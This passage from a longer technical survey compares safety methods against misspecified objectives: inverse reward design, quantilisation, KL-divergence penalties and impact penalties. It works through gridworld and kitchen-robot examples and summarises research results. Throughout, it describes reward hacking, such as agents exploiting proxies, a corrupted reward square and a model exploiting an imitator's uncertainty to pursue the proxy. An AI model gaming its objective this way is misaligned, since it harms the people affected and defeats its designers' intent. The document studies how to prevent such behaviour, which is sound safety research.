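Inverse reward design applies similar caution to the objective itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the proxy as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations she had in mind. Alice, the engineer who forgot about lava, wrote a proxy that worked well on a map of grass and dirt. The robot assumes she was more likely to write a proxy if it led to good behaviour on that map. The probability of each proxy is proportional to eᵏⱽ, where V is the true reward the proxy would produce there and k measures how good Alice is at writing proxies.

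Suppose she could have written either of two proxies. The one she chose leads the robot around the grass, and the other leads it across four squares of grass. In this example, k is 1 and only terrain matters.

| Alice's true view | Probability of writing the proxy she chose |
|---|---|
| Each grass square costs 1 point | 98 per cent |
| Each grass square is worth 1 point | 2 per cent |
| Each lava square costs 10 points | 50 per cent |
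| Each lava square is worth 10 points | 50 per cent |

Her choice of proxy is strong evidence that she dislikes grass, but it is no evidence about lava, because neither proxy would have led the robot across lava on her map. The robot can therefore be confident that she dislikes grass and still be uncertain about lava, even though the proxy assigns a definite score to both.

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose a direct route on a new map crosses two lava squares, and a detour loses 4 points for the extra time. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points a square, the direct route averages 0 points and the detour −4, so a robot that maximises its average score crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning. A robot that compares worst cases takes the detour, because the direct route could score −20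 and the detour still scores −4.

They tested this combination in a gridworld called Lavaland. In the simpler versions, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In the harder ones, it had no lava feature, only a long list of numbers for each square whose typical values depended on the terrain. The robot avoided the lava in both. On some squares, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings, one indicating grass and the other a target. The robot went instead to a target on which both sensors agreed, while a robot that followed the proxy literally went to the ambiguous squares. Overall, the method did substantially better than following the proxy literally.

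Exact inference is too slow for realistic problems, because the robot would have to work out what behaviour every alternative proxy would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling proxies or by treating the behaviour on the training map as if Alice had demonstrated it.

The method protects against things that were absent from the designer's tests and look different to the robot's sensors. It cannot distinguish lava from an unfamiliar surface that would make an excellent road, so it avoids both. It also errs when the tests included something harmful that the designer failed to notice. If Alice's map had contained lava and her proxy had sent the robot across it, the robot would have inferred that she didn't mind.

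### Penalising divergence from a reference policy

The most widely used form of conservative action is a penalty for behaving differently from a reference policy. As Marklund and colleagues describe, developers often apply one when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The reference policy is the pretrained model, which has learned to predict text. The system maximises

average proxy reward − (1/λ) × KL(P‖P₀)

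where KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(a) log[P(a)/P₀(a)]. P is the system's policy and P₀ is the reference policy. The second term, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the system often does things that the reference policy rarely does. The number λ sets how hard the system optimises. The best policy under this formula weights the reference policy's actions exponentially by proxy score, as in Cross and colleagues' railway junction, with λ as the optimising power.

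In that example, people value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, but the proxy gives the last one, a crash, a score of 1. With all four equally likely at first, the chance of a crash was 70 per cent at λ = 10. Suppose the reference policy instead causes a crash once in a million times and otherwise chooses equally among the three safe settings:

| λ | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
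|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.67 |
| 10 | 7 in a million | 0.87 |
| 50 | 4 in 10,000 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 6 per cent | 0.84 |
| 150 | 91 per cent | 0.08 |

Marklund and colleagues call this pattern "Goldilocks' Law" because the best amount of optimisation is neither too little nor too much. Their reference policy is the best that a designer could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or the true reward, rather than human behaviour. Several policies may be equally good by this standard, and the system starts by choosing among them at random. They prove (Theorem 3) that if some of these policies might turn out better than others, there is a proxy that carries arbitrarily little information about the true objective and still, at some λ, lets the system do better than its starting point.

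This is a hopeful result after their Theorem 1, which set a very high information requirement for safe full optimisation. But it shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist, not how to find them, how large the improvement is, or whether the proxy a designer has written is suitable.

A small amount of optimisation helps if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated across the reference policy's actions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives one example where they are and one where they are not, both starting from a reference policy with an average true reward of 0.31. In the first, the proxy overrates some poor but rare outputs, and the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimisation increases. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common, so the true reward falls from the start. A method that could change the outputs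 only within fixed limits ended at 0.60 with the first proxy, but the paper warns that such limits give no inherent protection against errors close to the reference policy.

A divergence limit also protects less well against rare harms than a quantiliser does. A quantiliser with q at 1 per cent has a divergence of at most 4.6, using natural logarithms, and makes a one-in-a-million harm no more likely than one in 10,000. But another policy with a divergence of 4.6 could cause that harm 38 per cent of the time if it otherwise behaved just like the reference policy. Because the divergence is an average, a policy can stay within the limit while making one rare action far more likely.

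Small divergences also add up over a long task, because the total is the sum of the average divergences at each step. A model that diverges by 0.01 per word reaches a total of 10 after a thousand words, which is enough in principle to raise the probability of a harm from one in a million to about 76 per cent.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

In practice, the reference policy is usually a model trained to predict what trusted people do, and being close to the model doesn't guarantee being close to the people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simple case in which the people never press a certain button, but the model assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance that they will. The model still predicts the people almost perfectly. A system that presses the button one time in a thousand matches the model exactly, but its divergence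 from the people is infinite.

Their main argument is that a good imitator must be uncertain about what people would do in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to many actions that they would never take. The system being trained can then exploit this uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues argue that it will often find a harmful way to do so, because "maximise the reward" takes few words to describe, and an ideal imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour.

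The proof of their Theorem 1 uses a device similar to the one in Cohen and Hutter's work on pessimism, but with the opposite effect. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is a second that predicts the same behavior until some unprecedented event and full pursuit of the proxy afterward. No past observation can rule out the second hypothesis. If it takes 100 more bits to describe, the imitator must assign it at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability of the first. A system can therefore wait for the event and then pursue nearly the maximum reward, with a total divergence from the imitator of about 100 bits. A language model that diverges by 0.01 bits per word would reach that total in 10,000 words.

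The limit depends on how simple the event and the proxy are to describe, not on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only by using up the simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis, which no real model does. It also shows only that a policy with high reward and low divergence exists, not that training will find it. To see whether the argument matters in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral-8x7B with a divergence penalty. The original model tended not to rule out simple behaviour, and the trained system exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They acknowledge that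 the test doesn't establish that the policies with the highest rewards are simple, which is one step of the argument. The model was also far weaker than current ones, so the experiment is only modest evidence about them.

Tightening the penalty would reduce the risk but also the benefit of training. Cohen and colleagues instead propose changing the imitator so that it asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. The system then avoids anything the person might not do, rather than only what the person definitely wouldn't. In theory this removes the problem, but the ideal version is as impractical to compute as the pessimistic agent, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

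### Harms inherited from the reference policy

Staying close to human behaviour also preserves the harm that people already do. *When to use quantilization* defends the approach by arguing that a designer may forget some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for broken furniture, since people notice when they break things, but much less plausible for harms that appear later or affect somebody else.

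Suppose that before anyone knew about ozone depletion, 30 per cent of refrigerator repairers released the old CFCs into the air because it was quicker, and a designer built a repair robot that earned reward for speed. A quantiliser with q at 30 per cent would have released the gas every time. A divergence penalty would hardly have discouraged this, since always doing something that the reference policy does 30 per cent of the time is a divergence of only 1.2. Either method could therefore have made the harm more than three times as common. The pessimistic agent would also have allowed it, because there was a precedent. If the designer's tests had included repairs in which the gas escaped, an agent using inverse reward design would have inferred that the designer accepted it, and would have allowed it too.

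Designers can improve the reference policy by choosing whose behaviour to copy. This is most useful for variables that people recognise but can't measure well. A carmaker without a formula for passenger comfort could train its cars to stay close to the habits of drivers whom passengers like. But if nobody has thought of a variable, the designer can't use it as a reason to copy one person rather than another.

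Tolerable behaviour may become intolerable at a larger scale, even when it is copied exactly. If repair robots released as much gas per repair as people did, but made repairs ten times as common, ten times as much gas would escape.

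## Impact penalties and conservative action compared

An impact penalty discourages large changes, while a conservative system avoids unusual behaviour. Harmful plans often involve both, so the two approaches frequently lead to the same choice. An invented example shows when they differ. A robot earns points for cleaning a kitchen, but its objective omits damage to the furniture and to a gas pipe under the sink. It can follow one of four plans.

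| Plan | Reward | Unlisted harm | True value | Measured impact | Probability under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Clean carefully | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.609 |
| Clean hastily and scuff the furniture | 9 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Use a solvent that corrodes the pipe | 10 | 100 | −90 | 6 | 0.001 |

True value is reward minus harm. The reference policy is what people do in the same kitchen. The designer doesn't know about the harm, so neither method can use the harm column. A robot that only maximises reward uses the solvent, which has a true value of −90.

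### What the robot chooses

With an impact penalty of weight 1, hasty cleaning scores 8 (9 minus 1), careful cleaning 7.5 and the solvent 4, so the robot cleans hastily. At weight 3, careful cleaning scores 6.5 and hasty cleaning 6, so the robot cleans carefully.

A quantiliser with q set to 0.1 chooses at random from the highest-earning tenth of what people do. That tenth consists of all the solvent use (0.1 per cent of jobs) and some of the hasty cleaning (9.9 per cent). The robot therefore uses the solvent on one job in 100 and cleans hastily on the rest.

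| Method | What the robot does | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty, weight 1 | Cleans hastily | 6 |
| Impact penalty, weight 3 | Cleans carefully | 8 |
| Impact penalty, weight above 16 | Nothing | 0 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | Uses the solvent in 1 per cent of jobs | 5.0 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | Uses the solvent in 0.2 per cent of jobs | 6.6 |
| Quantiliser, q = 1 | Imitates people | 6.5 |
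| Avoiding only unprecedented plans | Cleans hastily | 6 |
| Divergence penalty, λ = 1 | Uses the solvent in 0.5 per cent of jobs | 6.4 |
| Divergence penalty, λ = 10 | Uses the solvent in 99 per cent of jobs | −88.8 |

The impact penalty gives the best possible result at any weight between 2 and 16. No quantiliser can match it, because hasty cleaning earns more than careful cleaning and so always has some chance of being chosen. The best quantiliser, with q = 0.9, leaves out only the people who do nothing and averages 7.2.

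A small chance of disaster also adds up over many jobs. A quantiliser that uses the solvent in 1 per cent of jobs has a 63 per cent chance of using it at least once over 100 jobs.

The agent that avoids unprecedented plans is safe only until it sees someone use the solvent. If one cleaner in 1,000 uses it, the agent has an even chance of seeing this within about 700 jobs. After that, nothing stops the agent from using the solvent on every job.

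As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a divergence penalty rules out anything with zero probability under the reference policy. If people never used the solvent, even very strong optimisation would lead only to hasty cleaning. But if the probability of using it were one in 1,000, strong optimisation would lead to its use.

### When the impact measure misses the harm

Now suppose the measure doesn't register the corrosion, so the solvent's impact is 0.5, the same as careful cleaning. This could easily happen with a measure based on lost options. A thinner pipe still carries gas, so a robot that looks only a few days ahead would predict no lost options.

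The solvent now scores 2 points more than careful cleaning at every weight, so no weight makes the robot clean carefully. It uses the solvent until the weight reaches 20, and then does nothing.

Overman and Bayati prove that, in general, doing nothing beats a plan once the weight reaches the plan's extra reward divided by its measured impact. In the original example, this threshold is 16 for careful cleaning, 9 for hasty cleaning and 1.7 for the solvent. As the weight rises, the last plan that still beats doing nothing is the one with the most extra reward per unit of measured impact. If the measure omits the corrosion, that plan is the solvent.

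But the measure doesn't have to be accurate. If it gave the solvent any impact above 0.625, the solvent's threshold would be below 16, and the robot would clean carefully at some weights. So the measure could understate the original figure of 6 by almost 90 per cent and still be useful, although the range of suitable weights would be narrow.

Overman and Bayati also give a weight large enough to exclude every harmful plan. It is the largest extra reward of any plan, divided by the smallest measured impact of any harmful plan. In the original example this weight is 10, which still allows careful cleaning. When the measure misses the corrosion, the weight rises to 20, which rules out careful cleaning as well. A designer can't calculate it without knowing which plans are harmful.

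The faulty measure also illustrates Armstrong and Levinstein's warning about starting with a high weight and lowering it. If the weight started at 25, the robot would do nothing until the weight fell below 20, and its first action would be to use the solvent.

None of this affects the conservative methods, which don't use the measure.

### When people often cause the harm

Suppose instead that the measure works but 10 per cent of people use the solvent and only 51 per cent clean carefully. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 now uses the solvent every time and gets −90. With q = 0.5 it averages −12.8, and even plain imitation averages −3.2, which is worse than doing nothing. These changes don't affect the impact penalty, and at weight 3 the robot still cleans carefully.

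A quantiliser can be harmful on average even if few people use the solvent. At q = 0.1, the average true value falls below zero once more than about 0.6 per cent of people use it. The threshold is 3.5 per cent at q = 0.5 and 6.8 per cent for imitation. Designers who want a large improvement over human behaviour therefore need a much safer reference policy.

Such a solvent is most likely to be common if the pipe takes years to fail, because cleaners then have no reason to connect the leak with their work.

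Cohen and Hutter give a reason to prefer a mentor who demonstrates behaviour to one who watches the agent and intervenes. A mentor may fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, but may be very unlikely to carry it out by accident. This doesn't help with the solvent, because using it takes only one simple step.

### Existing harms and necessary changes

People scuff the furniture in 29 per cent of jobs, but a quantiliser with q = 0.1 scuffs it in 99 per cent. An impact penalty of weight 3 prevents scuffing however common it is.

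Neither method necessarily repairs old damage. An impact penalty discourages a robot from polishing out last year's scuffs, because doing so changes the furniture and earns no reward. A robot that imitates people will polish the furniture about as often as they do.

An impact penalty can also prevent large changes that people need. Suppose the kitchen already has a gas leak and someone should shut off the supply to the building. Shutting it off earns no cleaning points, and because it also cuts off the heating and cookers, its measured impact is 6. With a penalty weight of 3, shutting off the gas scores −18, while careful cleaning still scores 6.5, so the robot keeps cleaning. The designer could exempt shutting off the gas from the penalty, but only if they thought of leaks in advance.

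If 95 per cent of people would shut off the gas and the rest would keep cleaning, a robot that imitates them will usually do the right thing. Optimising for points makes the robot less reliable, because cleaning earns them. A quantiliser shuts off the gas 90 per cent of the time at q = 0.5 and half the time at q = 0.1. The reference policy offers no guidance on large changes that nobody has made before, such as a new kind of repair.

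### What each method costs

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward much more in some tasks than in others. In one set of SafeLife runs, Turner and colleagues found that their agent earned 98 per cent of the usual reward with just over half the usual side effects.

Overman and Bayati tested a similar penalty on two text adventure games. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible actions, and five copies of a weaker model rated each action's ethics. The penalty for an action grew with the difference between its ethics ratings and those of the least harmful action available.

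| Game | Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | No penalty | 21.5 per cent | 54.0 |
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 15 per cent target | 12.7 per cent | 55.5 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | No penalty | 30.0 per cent | 435 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | 10 per cent target | 8.2 per cent | 332 |

The penalty did not reduce the reward in the first game, but reduced it by about a quarter in the second. Good behavior in *Hero of Kendrickstone* often coincided with a high score.

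The main drawback of conservative action is that the system may do little better than the people it learns from. Cohen and Hutter expect a pessimistic agent to modestly outperform a human mentor, because people often miss reliable patterns in what they have seen, but their argument for this is only informal.

### Experiments on the same tasks

No published experiment seems to have compared an impact penalty with a quantiliser or a pessimistic agent on the same tasks. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright come closest in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020). They trained a "safe agent" in SafeLife whose only goal was to avoid side effects, then penalised the agent doing the task when its action probabilities differed from the safe agent's. They compared this with subtracting an impact penalty directly from the reward.

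They tested the agents on 100 new levels for each of four tasks. In "still" tasks, only the agent changes the patterns of cells, while in "dynamic" tasks the patterns also change by themselves. Miret and colleagues published their scores as graphs, not exact figures, and described the results as follows:

| Task | Impact penalty, compared with staying close to the safe agent |
|---|---|
| Remove cells, still | As fast, with slightly less reward and slightly fewer side effects |
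| Add cells, still | About the same, but slightly slower than one version |
| Remove cells, dynamic | Very few side effects, but failed the task |
| Add cells, dynamic | Slower than a newly trained safe agent allowed, and about equal to a reused one |

A safe agent trained on one task also worked on others without further training. For example, one trained on removing cells in still levels could guide an agent adding cells in dynamic levels.

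These results slightly favour staying close to a reference policy, but the comparison is limited because the impact penalty had the same weight, 0.3, in all four tasks. One would expect too high a weight to produce an agent that causes few side effects but doesn't finish its task, so a lower weight might have worked. Miret and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend strongly on such settings.

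The comparison also leaves out the main reason for using human behaviour as a reference. The safe agent learned from SafeLife's measure of side effects, so it had no way to avoid a harm that the measure missed. The equivalent in the kitchen example would be a reference policy that had learned to avoid the solvent only because the impact measure included corrosion.

Other studies test one approach at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) placed agents in a gridworld where the observed reward on one square was falsely high. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time there, with an average observed reward of about 0.92 and a true reward between 0.01 and 0.03. A quantilising agent had similar observed reward and much higher true reward, though its results varied much more between runs. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the SafeLife environment,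 tested a very simple impact penalty and found it produced safe behaviour only in limited scenarios.

### Using both at once

Amodei and colleagues suggested joining the two approaches by measuring impact against a cautious, reliable policy. In the kitchen, this policy could be careful cleaning, which would then count as having no impact, so the penalty wouldn't prevent it at any weight. The designer could safely choose a very high weight, provided the measure detected how other plans differed from careful cleaning. If it couldn't distinguish the solvent from careful cleaning, the robot would use the solvent at every weight.

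A robot could also rank plans by reward minus the impact penalty, and then quantilise. With a weight of 3 and q at 0.1, the average true values are:

| Situation | Penalty alone | Quantiliser alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 5.0 | 8 |
| Measure misses the corrosion | −90 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 per cent of people use the solvent | 8 | −90 | 8 |
| Both problems | −90 | −90 | −90 |

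Combining an impact penalty with conservative action fails badly only if the impact measure and the reference policy fail together. One cause can produce both failures. For example, when nobody knew that CFCs deplete ozone, neither the measure nor the reference policy would have guarded against that harm. The combination offers the most protection when cleaners know about a danger that the designer has overlooked.

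### Adding revision

Either method can make early failures less serious, so that the designer can learn from them. A robot that only maximises reward uses the solvent on its first job. With an impact penalty of weight 1, it scuffs the furniture instead, doing 3 points of harm instead of 100. If the owner notices and the designer deducts 3 points for scuffing, the robot switches to careful cleaning without having used the solvent.

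Overman and Bayati automate part of this process by raising the penalty's weight after each harmful action and lowering it slightly after each harmless one. Suppose the target is harm in 5 per cent of jobs, and the weight rises by 0.95 after each harmful job and falls by 0.05 after each harmless one. If the weight starts at 15, the kitchen robot cleans carefully for about 260 jobs, until the weight falls below 2. It then scuffs the furniture about once every 20 jobs, for an average true value of 7.9. If the weight starts at zero, the robot uses the solvent on the first job.

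Overman and Bayati compared the adjustable weight with a fixed one in a gridworld where wildlife was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both weights led to harm on about 23 per cent of steps, but the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70 and the fixed weight 62. In two sample runs, the adjustable weight caused less harm than the fixed one in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), so its total was slightly higher. The adjustment depended only on whether a step harmed any wildlife, not on how much. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate.

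Developers can also revise the reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes periodically replacing the reference policy with the latest version of the model, which worked better than keeping the original and gradually weakening the penalty. But each replacement lets the system move further from the behaviour people originally trusted. If the kitchen robot quantilised with q at 0.5 and its new behaviour became the reference each time, the probability of using the solvent would double each round. By the tenth round it would use nothing else, unless someone checked the new reference before adopting it.

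Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Proposition 5 that, under ideal conditions, revision and impact avoidance together lead to the best feasible state. In each round, the designer lists only the attributes that yield the most and the least utility per unit of budget.

The low-yielding attribute has to be on the list because the system can take budget only from attributes it may change. If the designer listed the two highest-yielding attributes, the system would balance them and then stop, even if another attribute still held budget that would do more good elsewhere.

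The proof has three steps:

1. No round lowers true utility, and utility has a maximum, so it must approach some limit.
2. The limit can't be a state where two attributes yield different amounts of utility per unit of budget, because another trade between them would raise utility further. It can't leave any budget unspent for the same reason.
3. When all the yields are equal and the budget is fully spent, no other feasible state is better. This step assumes that additional amounts of an attribute never become more valuable or cheaper as the attribute grows.

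Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the result needs the assumptions of both methods, each of which is hard to meet. In the kitchen, a designer who has never thought about the pipe can't rank it, and a robot whose measure misses corrosion can't hold the pipe's condition constant. Inspecting the kitchen between rounds could reveal the damage, but only if someone looks under the sink before the pipe leaks.
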